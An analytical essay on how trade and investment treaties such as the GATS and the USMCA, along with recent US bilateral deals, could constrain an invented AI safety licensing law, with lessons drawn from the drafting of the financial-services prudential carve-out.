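# Treaty exceptions for AI safety rules: lessons from the prudential carve-out in financial services

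## Trade commitments, exceptions and a sample AI safety law

In trade and investment treaties, governments accept limits on how they treat foreign goods, services and companies. These limits go well beyond tariffs. A rule that stops a foreign bank from opening branches, or makes a foreign software firm hand over its code, can breach a treaty even if the government adopted it for safety reasons and applies it to its own firms too. Most treaties therefore contain exceptions, which are clauses that excuse measures that would otherwise breach the treaty.

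The 1994 agreements that created the World Trade Organization (WTO) include an unusually broad exception for financial regulation. This clause, the prudential carve-out, lets states act "for prudential reasons" with few further conditions. Rules on advanced AI raise a similar difficulty, because a government may want to hold back a model before anyone can prove that it is dangerous, and negotiators drafted most existing exceptions with other risks in mind. Whether a similar clause for AI would help depends first on what states have promised and what happens when another state accuses them of breaking a promise.

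### What states promise on services

The most important treaty here is the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), which every WTO member accepts on joining. Under Article I of *The General Agreement on Trade in Services and Related Instruments* (1994), it applies to any government measure that affects trade in services. A company can trade a service in four ways. It can sell across the border, serve a customer who travels to it, set up a branch or subsidiary in the customer's country, or send staff there. A developer in California that answers queries from a user in Paris is probably selling across the border. If it sells the same model through a Paris subsidiary, it is trading through a local presence. Government measures include those of regional and local authorities and of private bodies that exercise powers delegated by a government, so a private laboratory that tests AI models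 on a state's behalf could put that state in breach.

Under most-favoured-nation treatment, a state must treat the services and suppliers of each WTO member no less favourably than those of any other country. Licensing Japanese developers faster than Korean ones would be a problem even if the state had made no commitments on AI, because the duty covers every measure within the agreement unless the state has listed an exemption. A state may still recognise another country's safety certificates, but it must then give other interested members an adequate opportunity to negotiate a comparable deal.

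National treatment requires a state to treat foreign suppliers no less favourably than like domestic ones. The duty applies only in the sectors that a state has entered in its schedule (the annexed list of what it has agreed to open up), and only on the conditions it wrote there. But under Article XVII, even formally identical treatment counts as less favourable if it shifts the conditions of competition towards domestic suppliers. Lawyers call this de facto discrimination, meaning that a neutrally worded rule results in worse treatment of foreigners. Under a footnote, states need not make up for competitive disadvantages that are inherent in being foreign, such as (presumably) distance or an unfamiliar language.

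A market access commitment, also made sector by sector, is a promise not to impose any of the six kinds of limit listed in Article XVI, whether or not they discriminate against foreign suppliers. These are limits on the number of suppliers, the value of transactions or assets, the quantity of output, the number of employees, the legal form a supplier must take, and the share of foreign capital. A state with a full commitment that grants only three AI licences breaches it even if foreigners win all three. A total ban can also breach it, because it works like a quota of zero. The ban on output quotas does not cover limits on the inputs a supplier uses, so it might not cover a cap on computing power.

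A safety test that any number of firms can pass appears to regulate quality rather than quantity. Article VI, on domestic regulation, covers rules of that kind. In sectors where a state has made commitments, it must administer its general rules reasonably, objectively and impartially, and decide on complete licence applications within a reasonable time. States must also generally provide some independent review of their decisions. The members agreed to develop common disciplines so that licensing and technical standards would rest on objective and transparent criteria and be no more burdensome than necessary to ensure the quality of the service.

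Until those disciplines are in force for a sector, a weaker rule applies. A state breaks it only by applying a requirement that undercuts its commitments, fails the criteria just listed, and could not reasonably have been expected of it when it made the commitments. That last condition usually helps regulators, but probably less so for AI. Many commitments date from the 1990s, when hardly anyone expected licences for language models, so a state would struggle to argue that its trading partners should have foreseen them.

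A state can also withdraw a commitment on three months' notice once it has been in force for three years. Other members that stand to lose can demand compensation, typically better access in another sector. If the talks fail, they can go to arbitration, and if the state ignores the result, they may withdraw equivalent benefits of their own. A state owes no compensation when an exception applies.

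### Digital trade chapters and investment treaties

Newer trade agreements add commitments that fit software more closely. According to *Toward international cooperation on foundational AI models* (Meltzer, 2023), governments agree to let data flow across borders, not to require firms to keep data in the country, and not to demand access to source code as a condition of entering the market. The source code commitment is a problem for anyone who wants to inspect an AI model's internals. All three have exceptions for legitimate goals such as privacy and consumer protection, and bind only the parties to the particular agreement.

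Meltzer, writing for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, wants trade agreements to do more for AI governance. One option he lists is a commitment to base AI regulation on a risk assessment, modelled on the WTO's rules for food safety and for animal and plant health. This would make arbitrary rules harder to defend, which seems good. But it would also constrain a government that wants to act before anyone knows how to assess the risks convincingly, so it is unclear whether the commitment would favour safety on balance.

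Investment treaties protect companies that invest in a foreign country. More than two thousand are in force, most of them between two states. A typical treaty promises foreign investors national treatment, most-favoured-nation treatment and "fair and equitable treatment", a vague standard that tribunals have applied to arbitrary conduct and sometimes to broken assurances. It also promises compensation for expropriation, which can include indirect expropriation, where a regulation destroys most of an investment's value but leaves the owner's title intact. These protections apply only if the company has an investment in the country. A subsidiary or a data centre would normally qualify, but a developer that only sells access over the internet from its home country may not be protected.

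### How a dispute runs

Only governments can bring cases at the WTO, so a company that objects to a foreign law has to persuade its own government to bring one. That government first asks for consultations. If these don't produce a settlement, normally within 60 days, it can ask for a panel, usually of three people, to hear the case.

The panel first decides whether there was a breach. The complaining state must identify the measure, show that a commitment covers it, and show how it breaks that commitment, for instance that a licensing rule has shifted competition in favour of local firms. If it fails, the case ends. If it succeeds, the defending state may plead an exception, but must prove that it applies. Article XIV, which contains the general exceptions of the GATS, does not spell out this burden of proof. The WTO's appeal judges ruled in 1997, in a dispute over American limits on woven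 wool shirts from India, that whichever side asserts a claim or a defence has to prove it.

Much depends on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose a state blocks a new model because nobody can tell whether it would help someone build a biological weapon, and the evidence points neither way. The complaining state can prove the ban fairly easily, since it is a matter of public record. The defending state must show that the ban was necessary to protect life or health. It must also satisfy the chapeau, the opening paragraph of Article XIV, which bars arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination and disguised trade restrictions. Tribunals do not demand certainty, so the result would depend on how much evidence they accept as enough. But if the evidence is evenly balanced, the side with the burden loses, so the uncertainty that led the state to act would weaken its defence.

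If the defence fails, the panel recommends that the state bring its law into line with the agreement, but awards no damages for past losses. The WTO's members then adopt the ruling unless all of them, including the winner, agree not to. The loser can stall this by appealing, because since December 2019 the WTO has had too few appeal judges to hear cases. After adoption, the losing state gets a reasonable period to comply. If it does not comply and the two sides cannot agree on compensation, the members, sitting as the Dispute Settlement Body, may authorise the winner to suspend its own commitments towards the loser. In practice the winner can raise tariffs or close service markets, up to roughly the value of the trade it has lost. Nobody can force the state to repeal the law, so a government that cares enough about a safety rule can keep it and accept the retaliation.

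Investor–state arbitration, in which a foreign investor sues a state directly for compensation, skips most of this. The investor needs no help from its government, the tribunal is usually three arbitrators appointed for that case alone, and national courts can enforce an award of compensation. If the treaty contains an exception, the state again generally has to prove that it applies.

### Exceptions, carve-outs, exclusions and reservations

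Negotiators can protect a law from trade commitments in several ways, and trade writers often use the names for these methods loosely. The methods differ in who must prove what, and when.

Article XIV(b) of the GATS is a standard exception for measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". A state that relies on it has to justify the specific rule, its use against the specific risk, and the way it is applied.

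A carve-out is also an exception, but it covers a whole field of regulation and has few conditions. The prudential carve-out is the main example. A finance ministry that relies on it does not have to show that its measure was "necessary", because that word does not appear in the carve-out. The carve-out is still a defence, so the state needs it only after the other side has shown a breach.

An exclusion takes a subject out of the treaty entirely. The GATS excludes services supplied "in the exercise of governmental authority", meaning services that are neither commercial nor in competition with other suppliers. If a state runs a free AI testing institute that competes with nobody, the testing service is outside the agreement. The exclusion does not cover a law that forces private developers to submit to the tests, because that law affects their commercial services. Because an exclusion limits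 what the treaty covers, it comes up at the start of a case, before any question of whether a breach can be excused.

A country-specific reservation protects only the state that wrote it. When the GATS began, the European Community listed an exemption from most-favoured-nation treatment for film and television co-production agreements with particular countries, so that it could keep favouring those partners. But a state normally has to enter its reservations when it takes on the commitment, and few people in 1994 were thinking about AI licences. A carve-out or an exclusion can cover laws that nobody has thought of yet. That is much of its appeal for a fast-moving technology, and also why trading partners worry about abuse.

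### The sample licensing law

It is easier to see how these rules work with a definite law to apply them to. The following one is invented, and no country has enacted it. Suppose that a state with few large AI developers of its own adopts these provisions:

1. The law applies to every provider, domestic or foreign, that offers a general-purpose AI model in the country, if the model's capabilities exceed a threshold that the regulator sets.
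2. Before release, the model must pass safety tests run by independent evaluators.
3. The provider must open the model's source code and its weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves) to those evaluators.
4. The provider must wait 90 days before using a model to build its successor.
5. The regulator may refuse a licence while the evidence about the model's safety is incomplete.

The text makes no distinction by nationality, but most of the firms it covers are foreign. The 90-day wait also applies to what these firms do inside their own laboratories, most of which are in other countries.

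The sample law's provisions are close to real proposals. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, published an outline for American legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) names five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for the industry as a whole. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), his proposals include mandatory tests by government agencies or organisations they license. Evaluators would get roughly the access that employees have, and the government could block both commercial releases and internal training runs that pose an unacceptable risk. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for such decisions, to prevent arbitrary or secretive ones. Article VI of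 the GATS already requires something close to this.

The sample law's 90-day wait comes from the same plan. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), while Anthropic has adopted only 14 for itself. The sample law leaves out the plan's export controls and data-centre restrictions aimed at China, because measures that single out one country raise separate most-favoured-nation and national security questions. Including them would make it harder to see how tribunals treat a law that is neutral on its face.

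The European Union already has binding rules that cover some of the same ground. Its AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including notifying the Commission, assessing and reducing risks, and reporting incidents, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. *Article 55* of the Act also requires these providers to evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). The providers do this testing themselves, whereas the sample law requires outsiders to do it. But under *Article 92*, the EU's AI Office can run its own evaluations, and the Commission can appoint independent experts for them and request access to source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, extends the possible access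 to model weights and anything the provider's own employees can reach. The EU has enforced its duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The AI Act has no waiting period and does not require providers of these models to obtain a licence before release. The July regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market as an urgent interim measure if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, but the Commission must first make a prima facie (provisional) finding that the provider has infringed the Act. The sample law goes further by letting its regulator refuse a licence merely because not enough is known yet. This provision makes the law precautionary, meaning that it applies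 before the evidence of harm is conclusive, and is probably the hardest to defend under an ordinary exception.

The assumption that most affected firms are foreign is also realistic. The AI Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), a threshold that the Commission is now reviewing. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) reports that 7 of the 12 developers that have probably crossed it are American and 1 is European. Nagrath, who writes for a Washington think tank that opposes the Act's burdens on American firms, presents these figures as evidence of a disproportionate burden. They do not show that the threshold is aimed at Americans, who build most of the largest models and would bear most of the cost of almost any rule about them. But national treatment depends on the conditions of competition,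 so the state with the sample law could not answer a complaint simply by pointing out that its own developers must follow the same rules.

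## Treaty clauses that AI safety rules can breach

Newer trade agreements can expose a state to claims that the GATS does not, because the GATS has no rules on source code or data. The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), in force since July 2020, has rules on both. If Canada adopted the sample licensing law, most of the developers it covered would be American, and the United States could complain under Chapter 19, on digital trade.

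The chapter, in the International Trade Administration's *Digital Trade* (2023), covers government measures that affect trade by electronic means, but not government procurement or information that a government holds. Canada could therefore set almost any conditions it liked for the models that its own ministries buy, but it runs into difficulties when it regulates the models that everyone else buys.

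### The capability threshold and the 90-day wait

Under Article 19.4 of the USMCA, a member may not give another member's digital products "less favorable treatment" than it gives other like digital products. Digital products include computer programs, text and images that are produced for commercial sale and can be transmitted electronically. A model that customers download easily fits this definition, but one that stays on its developer's servers fits less well because customers receive only its answers. If it is a service instead, the USMCA's services chapter applies, with its own duties of national treatment and market access. That chapter covers every sector except those a member has listed, the reverse of the GATS approach, so Canada could not easily reply that it had promised nothing about AI.

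It is less clear whether a threshold that applies to everyone can amount to less favourable treatment. In a November 2025 letter to the US Trade Representative, seventeen Democratic members of Congress argue that it can, because Article 19.4 covers any law with a greater effect on foreign firms, even one that treats domestic firms identically (Office of Rep. Jayapal, 2025). They add that earlier US agreements required proof of intent to discriminate before a neutral law could count as a breach.

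This reading probably goes too far, because the article compares "like" products. If a Canadian model scores just below the threshold and competes with an American one just above it, only the American developer has to pay for tests and wait for a licence. The case for a breach is then fairly strong, unless a panel accepts that the difference in capability makes the two products unlike. If no Canadian model competes with the American ones, it is hard to say whom the law favours. A footnote extends the comparison to products from outside the USMCA, so a lighter regime for a French rival would count too.

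The 90-day wait raises the same issue more sharply because it binds only developers above the threshold. A company just below the threshold can train its next model without pausing and catch up with the leaders, which are mostly American. An American negotiator would call this discrimination in fact. Canada would answer that a rule about the most capable models has to apply to whoever builds them. The wait doesn't require anyone to hand over code or move data, so the rest of the chapter doesn't seem to cover it.

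American industry and its allies make the broader complaint that AI rules single out American firms. Nagrath points to fines under the EU AI Act, which can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Sales of unrelated products could therefore increase a fine for an AI violation. Microsoft, for example, had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, while its AI business was running at about $13 billion a year. Chinese developers carry much less of the burden because their chatbots have 0.03% of the European market, compared with more than 95% for American ones.

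The comparison with China is weak evidence of discrimination. Chinese firms have few duties in Europe because they sell little there, and a Chinese model that became popular would face the same rules. The argument about fines is stronger, although the 7% ceiling is for banned uses such as social scoring, and the ceiling for providers of general-purpose models is 3%. Two companies could commit the same violation with similar models and face very different maximum fines. But the formula would treat a diversified European company the same way, and a fixed fine small enough for a start-up would do little to deter Microsoft.

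*Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2025), a technology trade association's submission to the USMCA review, also proposes treaty language under which AI requirements should be based on risk and avoid "arbitrary numerical thresholds" of users or computing power that disadvantage particular suppliers. The sample law measures capabilities, which is closer to measuring risk. But a regulator still has to pick a score, and if it picked one just above the best domestic model's, most people would suspect it of doing so to exempt domestic firms.

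### Tests before release and refused licences

Article 15.5 of the USMCA, the market access article in its services chapter, forbids much the same limits as its GATS counterpart, so a test that any safe model can pass probably does not breach it. The regulator's power to refuse a licence while evidence is incomplete is harder to classify. A single refusal, with reasons and a route to reapply, is still a decision about quality. But if the regulator refuses every application because the science of testing is immature, the effect is a ban. In *US – Gambling* (2005), WTO judges treated a ban on remote gambling as a quota of zero.

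A requirement to use particular evaluators can also cause problems if other countries have already tested the model. CCIA wants each USMCA member to accept the results of the others' assessments. This would avoid a lot of duplicated work, but it would also tie Canada to the weakest testing regime of the three unless the members first agreed on what an adequate test is.

### Source code, weights and the word "specific"

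The sample law conflicts most directly with the treaty by making access to code a condition of release. Under Article 19.16, a member may not require access to the source code of software owned by a person from another member, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software.

Model weights are probably not source code in the ordinary sense, because they are numbers learned in training rather than code written by programmers. The chapter defines an algorithm as a defined sequence of steps for solving a problem or obtaining a result, but does not define source code or mention weights. A developer could argue that the weights and the program that runs them together make up a sequence of steps, and so fit the definition of an algorithm. *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy* (Jones, Collins and colleagues, 2024)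 reports that computer scientists have no settled definition of source code. It suggests that a tribunal might reasonably stretch the term to cover training data, or even the interfaces through which outsiders send queries to a model.

Evaluators can test a model much more thoroughly if they can see its weights and internal activity than if they can only ask it questions. A Canadian regulator might stay outside Article 19.16 by demanding the weights but not the source code.

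If it did want the code, it would need the exception in the article's second paragraph. That exception lets a regulatory body or judicial authority require a company to preserve the code and make it available "to the regulatory body", but only "for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding" and subject to safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. If a released model helped someone break into a hospital's network, for example, the regulator could open an investigation into that model, and the exception would clearly allow it to order the developer to produce the relevant code.

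Routine testing before release is harder to fit within the exception. The sample law makes every developer of a covered model open its code, whether or not anyone suspects a fault. The word "specific" seems to mean a particular inquiry into a particular matter. If a standing requirement for all models counted, the exception would cancel most of the rule, which concerns conditions for sale. Jones and colleagues note that critics read the American texts as allowing access case by case, with no room for advance checks like those in the EU AI Act. The members of Congress who wrote in November 2025 agree that the exception would not save laws requiring outside audits.

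But there is a decent argument that a regulator's examination of one named model before release is specific enough. "Inspection" and "examination" are ordinary words for routine supervision. Health inspectors visit restaurants that nobody has complained about, and bank examiners don't need to suspect fraud. The paragraph doesn't require suspicion, and it overrides the ban on access as a condition of sale.

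The sample law would probably still fail as written, because it applies automatically to every covered model and sends the code to independent evaluators rather than the regulator. A redraft could improve its chances by having the regulator order access model by model, appoint the evaluators as its agents, and let them read the code on the developer's premises. The EU's powers to request code while evaluating a particular model are closer to this design.

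Some newer treaties give regulators more room. In the digital trade agreement between the UK and Ukraine, the exception drops the word "specific" and also covers a "designated conformity assessment body", an organisation that checks products against legal requirements. Jones and colleagues consider this significant progress, but the agreement does not define such a body, so private AI auditors may not qualify. The CPTPP, a Trans-Pacific trade pact, gives regulators less room. Its source code article lets governments require changes to code so that it complies with the law, but has no express exception for access to the code.

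Governments had good reason to write these clauses, because some states used their licensing systems to extract technology from foreign companies, and a company can't get its code back once a local competitor has it. There is also a safety argument for the clauses. If thirty regulators each held a copy of a dangerous model's code and weights, thieves would have thirty more places to steal them from.

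Jones and colleagues doubt that the clauses help much against forced disclosure, because the governments that practise it have not signed them and a company cannot normally invoke them itself. They would prefer to drop the clauses and rely on trade secret law, which companies can enforce in national courts. But trade secret rules mainly restrain dishonest acquisition and misuse of confidential information, and a regulator that openly demands code under a statute does neither. Without the clauses, a developer that distrusts a particular government would lose some protection.

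In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for source code provisions in trade agreements, along with rules on data flows and server locations, because it wanted room to regulate AI and other digital technologies. Two years later it was writing source code provisions into new bilateral deals.

### Moving and storing weights

The sample law has no rules on data, but a regulator worried about theft would soon want some. It might forbid developers to send a model's weights to countries with poor security, or require evaluators to run the model on servers in Canada. Article 19.11 forbids restrictions on moving information across borders for the business of a "covered person", broadly an investor or service supplier from another member. Article 19.12 forbids requiring a covered person to use or locate computing facilities in a country as a condition for doing business there. The definition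 of "covered person" excludes financial firms, which have their own chapter.

Article 19.11 has an exception for measures that are necessary for a legitimate public policy objective, as long as they are not arbitrary or a disguised restriction on trade and go no further than needed. Article 19.12 has no exception of its own, but the USMCA's general exceptions, in Article 32.1, bring parts of GATS Article XIV into the digital chapter, including the exception for life and health. The ban in Article 19.12 is therefore not quite absolute, although the members of Congress treat it that way. Canada could argue that local testing or a source code demand was necessary, but it would have to prove it.

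### The American bilateral deals of 2025 and 2026

Since October 2025 the United States has concluded ten "agreements on reciprocal trade", in which its partners accept new obligations and typically get some limit on American tariffs in return. CCIA's *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026) compiles their wording. Nine of the ten partners promise, in nearly identical words, not to discriminate against American digital services or American products delivered digitally. The tenth, Bangladesh, makes the promise only for digital products.

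The clause does not define discrimination. CSIS's *The New Containment Doctrine*, a Washington think tank analysis, describes the wording as deliberately broad and aimed at rules for large online platforms. An AI threshold that covers mostly American firms would be an obvious next target. A partner's lawyers do have one good textual argument that the clause might not reach neutral laws with uneven effects. The same agreements ban digital services taxes that discriminate "in law or in fact", but the general digital clause lacks those words.

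The source code clauses are stricter than the USMCA's. Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry's *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART)* contains the full text of the deal Malaysia signed on 26 October 2025. Under Article 3.4, Malaysia may not make American companies provide access to a particular technology, production process, source code "or other proprietary knowledge" as a condition for doing business. Weights are almost certainly proprietary knowledge, so the argument that might allow a demand for weights under the USMCA fails here. The exception for specific investigations, which all ten deals have, mentions only source code and algorithms expressed in it. Read literally, it would let a regulator investigating an accident demand the code but not the weights, which are more useful. The drafters may not have intended this.

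The deals differ in what surrounds these two clauses:

| Partner | Clause on services | Source code exceptions beyond specific investigations |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina, Indonesia | No new barriers that treat US suppliers worse than domestic or third-country ones; address existing barriers | Government procurement |
| Jordan | Same as Argentina and Indonesia | None |
| Ecuador | No new barriers that "restrict" US suppliers; address existing barriers | Government procurement |
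| Cambodia, Taiwan | No new barriers that treat US suppliers worse | None |
| Bangladesh | No discrimination, except where its other trade agreements leave it free | Procurement; negotiated contracts |
| El Salvador, Guatemala | None | None |
| Malaysia | Extends to the US its services commitments to other countries, except those to ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc | Procurement; negotiated contracts; critical infrastructure; changes to code needed to comply with the law; prudential reasons |

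Ecuador's services clause is probably the most dangerous for an AI law because it requires no comparison with other firms. A licence that burdened all firms equally could still be a new barrier that restricts American suppliers.

Malaysia's deal has the most exceptions. A footnote to the discrimination clause confirms that Malaysia "has the right to regulate in the public interest". No other deal has this footnote. It begins "for greater certainty", the usual treaty phrase for a clarification, so it may not excuse a measure that does discriminate. The source code clause also has a prudential exception, and a second footnote explains that the term "prudential reasons" "includes" the soundness of financial firms and the safety of payment systems. Malaysia could argue that the list is open and that AI safety belongs on it, but the argument would be weak because everything listed concerns finance.

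Most of the deals also require partners to admit, without further conformity assessment, American goods that meet American or international standards. This rule could cover a household robot that contains an AI model. A model sold over the internet is probably not a good, so the rule would mostly not apply to the sample law's tests.

There is no panel to settle these questions. A party that thinks the other has broken the agreement should seek consultations "when practicable" and may then take action under its own law. In practice Washington decides whether a partner's AI law discriminates, and the exceptions serve mainly as arguments in the consultations. None of the six deals signed by early 2026 was in force when CSIS examined them, and each can take effect only after both sides complete their domestic procedures. South Korea has made a similar but non-binding commitment, which also covers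 "unnecessary barriers".

### Lobbying over the USMCA review

The USMCA requires its members to review it after six years, and the digital chapter, Chapter 19, was contested in the 2026 review. Most industry groups asked the US government to keep the chapter unchanged. CCIA argued that it had proved flexible, and that nobody had produced credible evidence that it would block reasonable laws in the United States. CCIA also proposed an AI annex, in which members would promise not to require disclosure of model weights as a condition for marketing an AI application, and would confirm that the existing rules on digital trade, services and investment apply to AI. Other parts of the annex would help regulators, for example by creating a forum for identifying risks and having governments share test results.

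The request on weights suggests that industry does not think Article 19.16 clearly covers them already, though it may only have wanted to remove doubt. If the members accepted the request without an exception, a Canadian regulator could no longer avoid the source code clause by asking for weights instead.

*USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026), from ITIF, the think tank that published Nagrath's analysis, argues for expanding the chapter to cover AI and security. It presents source code protection as a safeguard against forced disclosure of intellectual property. It also favours narrowing the procurement exclusion, which governments can use to keep data within their borders. Narrowing it would matter quite a lot to an AI regulator, since public purchasing is the one area where the chapter does not constrain the regulator.

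The opponents want the reverse. The American consumer advocacy group Public Citizen objects in *Big Tech Pushes for More Giveaways in USMCA Review* (2025) that size and systemic risk are the reasons to regulate some companies more heavily than others. In their November 2025 letter, members of Congress asked to remove Article 19.16 and offered replacement wording for the articles on discrimination and data.

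On 22 July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Jan Schakowsky wrote to the Trade Representative, and they also wanted the source code provisions removed (Office of Rep. Schakowsky, 2026). They asked whether officials had discussed AI secrecy with technology executives, whether anyone had traded such provisions for political donations, and whether the administration would refuse to sign agreements that pre-empt AI regulation. The letter contains no evidence that anyone traded provisions for donations.

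It also overstates two points. It says industry is trying to bar governments from requesting information on how model weights operate, but CCIA asked for a ban on mandatory disclosure of the weights as a condition of marketing. It also says Article 19.16 allows access only in open investigations, but the text mentions inspections and examinations too. The main concern still holds, because the sample law needs compulsory access before release, which both the article and the proposed annex would restrict.

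Neither side has got its way so far. On 1 July 2026 the United States declined to extend the agreement in its current form, so it remains in force but faces annual reviews. ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026), kept by an association of trade compliance professionals, recorded no change to Chapter 19 and no formal proposal on AI source code or weights as of 18 October. Canada suspended its talks with Washington in August. Comments for the 2027 review are due on 12 January.

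### What remains untested

ICPA has found no completed panel report under Chapter 19. No WTO panel or investment tribunal appears to have ruled on an AI safety rule either. It is therefore an open question whether a weights file contains an algorithm and whether a pre-release test is a "specific" examination.

CCIA takes the lack of lawsuits as a sign that the rules leave governments enough room to regulate. It could equally mean that governments give way before anyone sues. Jones and colleagues, citing press reports, write that during drafting the EU scaled back the AI Act's provisions on access to source code to keep them consistent with its own trade agreements. Canada repealed its digital services tax under American pressure without any panel hearing the case. A count of lawsuits would miss both examples, though they don't show how often governments give way.

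Canada may provide an early test. Its government consulted the public between July and September 2026 on labelling AI-generated content, tracking serious AI incidents and monitoring AI agents. None of these measures obviously requires access to source code, and incident reports would probably raise few problems under Article 19.16. A later law that let inspectors look inside a model before release would come much closer to breaching that article.

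## How the financial carve-out was drafted

Financial regulators had to deal with trade commitments long before AI regulators did. The Uruguay Round, the 1986–1994 trade talks that created the WTO, was the first to cover services, largely because American financial companies pushed for it. According to Raghavan's *Financial Services, the WTO and Initiatives for Global Financial Reform*, American Express had wanted a services treaty since 1979 because it could not get into some foreign markets and existing trade agreements covered only goods. The European Community also wanted finance included, as a British minister confirmed in Parliament in June 1990 (Hansard, 1990).

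### What the regulators feared

Prudential rules aim to keep financial firms sound and to protect their customers, for example by making banks hold enough capital to absorb losses. *Trade liberalization and prudential regulation* (Key, 1999), an article by a member of the US Federal Reserve's staff, reports that supervisors worried a trade agreement would interfere with such rules and told negotiators they could not accept finance in the GATS without a specific exception. *The post-Uruguay Round negotiations on financial services* (Key, 2009), a later talk, mentions another demand, that the people who decide financial disputes should have financial expertise. The regulators got both the exception and the expertise requirement.

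In an April 1990 memo, Timothy Geithner, then a junior official at the US Treasury, raised the possibility that other countries would challenge the American separation of commercial and investment banking, as well as the rules of individual US states. Public Citizen obtained the memo through a freedom of information request. *Answering critical questions about conflicts between financial reregulation and WTO rules* (Wallach and Tucker, 2010), written by two of its staff, uses the memo to argue that the carve-out needs rewriting. American rules of this kind applied to domestic and foreign banks alike, but foreign governments still objected to some of them. Key reports that the EU found it hard to accept the American ban on affiliations between banks and insurers.

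Negotiators can protect such rules by keeping the treaty's promises narrow or by adding a broad exception. The United States began with narrow promises in its October 1989 proposal, which defined market access and national treatment so that they covered only overt discrimination, according to Wallach and Tucker. The final GATS also covers neutral quotas and de facto discrimination, which made regulators more dependent on the exception.

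### The drafts of 1989 to 1991

Services negotiators first discussed finance in September 1989 and broadly agreed that governments needed discretion over prudential rules, according to Mulas (2022) in *The Financial Services Regime in International Economic Law*. Raghavan (1989) reported in *U.S. and Japan Differ with EEC over Financial Services* that the United States and Japan disagreed with the European Community over harmonising national rules and over whether to apply certain principles of the GATT, the existing agreement on trade in goods. Mexico, India and many other developing countries wanted protection of their young financial industries to count as prudential. That would have let a state defend almost any barrier to foreign banks, which probably helps to explain why others wanted limits on the clause.

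In June 1990 a working group on financial services considered five options for the carve-out. The narrowest excused only departures from national treatment. Two covered all "reasonable" prudential measures, one of them with a list of examples. Another gave states an unqualified right to act, and the last tried to define the permitted measures precisely. Wallach and Tucker argue that every option would have left governments more room than the final text does. This seems wrong for the narrowest option, which would not have excused a cap on the size of banks, because such a cap breaches market access rules.

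The European Communities submitted a draft on 10 July 1990. It would have let states take "reasonable measures to safeguard the integrity of the financial system", but only to prevent or solve a serious economic or financial disturbance. States also could not apply the measures in a way that arbitrarily or unjustifiably discriminated against foreign providers. USTR's *Responses of the United States to the Panel's Advance Questions* (2014), filed in *Argentina – Financial Services*, the only WTO dispute to test the carve-out, quotes the passage.

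In September, Malaysia proposed a very different text on behalf of the SEACEN countries, a group of Asian states whose central banks work together. It reserved supervisors' right to oversee foreign institutions, protect depositors and investors, and keep the financial system stable, and it exempted prudential measures from dispute settlement. It would also have let supervisors reject applicants without giving reasons and ruled out review of any prudential refusal to let a foreign firm set up. The group also opposed prior consultation on safeguard measures for finance, according to Cornford (2004), in *The WTO Negotiations on Financial Services*, a United Nations discussion paper.

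Two proposals circulated when ministers met in Brussels that December. Canada, Japan, Sweden and Switzerland wanted to add "reasonable measures taken for prudential reasons" to the treaty's general exceptions. The SEACEN countries attached their new clause to the article on domestic regulation and left out the word "reasonable". Their clause, which Mulas reproduces, matches the first sentence of the present carve-out almost word for word. The broad language that the United States later defended therefore appeared in a draft from Asian central banks a year before the final text.

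Canada, Japan, Sweden and Switzerland tried again on 15 October 1991, proposing to ban prudential measures that arbitrarily or unjustifiably restricted foreign providers. The ban would also have covered arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between domestic and foreign providers or between countries. The talks continued informally until 20 December 1991, when Arthur Dunkel, the head of the GATT, issued a draft of all the agreements, including the carve-out in its present form.

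Paragraph 2(a) of the Annex on Financial Services, headed "Domestic Regulation", provides that a member "shall not be prevented from taking measures for prudential reasons", whatever the rest of the GATS requires. The examples given after the word "including" are the protection of investors, depositors, insurance policy holders and people to whom a financial firm owes a fiduciary duty (a duty to act in their interest), and "the integrity and stability of the financial system". Under the anti-avoidance sentence that follows, a member may not use prudential measures that do not conform with the agreement "as a means of avoiding" its commitments or obligations.

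| Text | Measures covered | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| European Communities, July 1990 | "Reasonable" measures to safeguard the integrity of the financial system | Must prevent or solve a serious disturbance; no arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination |
| SEACEN, September 1990 | Supervision, sound practice, protection of depositors and investors, stability | None, and no dispute settlement |
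| Canada, Japan, Sweden, Switzerland, December 1990 | "Reasonable" measures for prudential reasons, with a closed list of aims | Presumably those of the general exceptions |
| SEACEN, December 1990 | Measures for prudential reasons, with aims as examples | None stated |
| Canada, Japan, Sweden, Switzerland, October 1991 | Prudential measures | No arbitrary or unjustifiable restriction or discrimination |
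| Final text, December 1991 | Measures for prudential reasons, with aims as examples | No use as a means of avoiding commitments |

### What AI drafters can learn from the deletions

The European requirement of a serious disturbance would have limited the clause to emergencies. Supervisors apply capital requirements every day to healthy banks, and under that draft a state defending those requirements might have had to show that a crisis was coming. The sample licensing law is also routine, since it requires every model above the threshold to be tested, and most will probably prove safe enough. An AI exception for "serious incidents" might cover an order to withdraw a dangerous model, but it would be a poor defence for the tests. Drafters who want to protect licensing should leave out such a condition.

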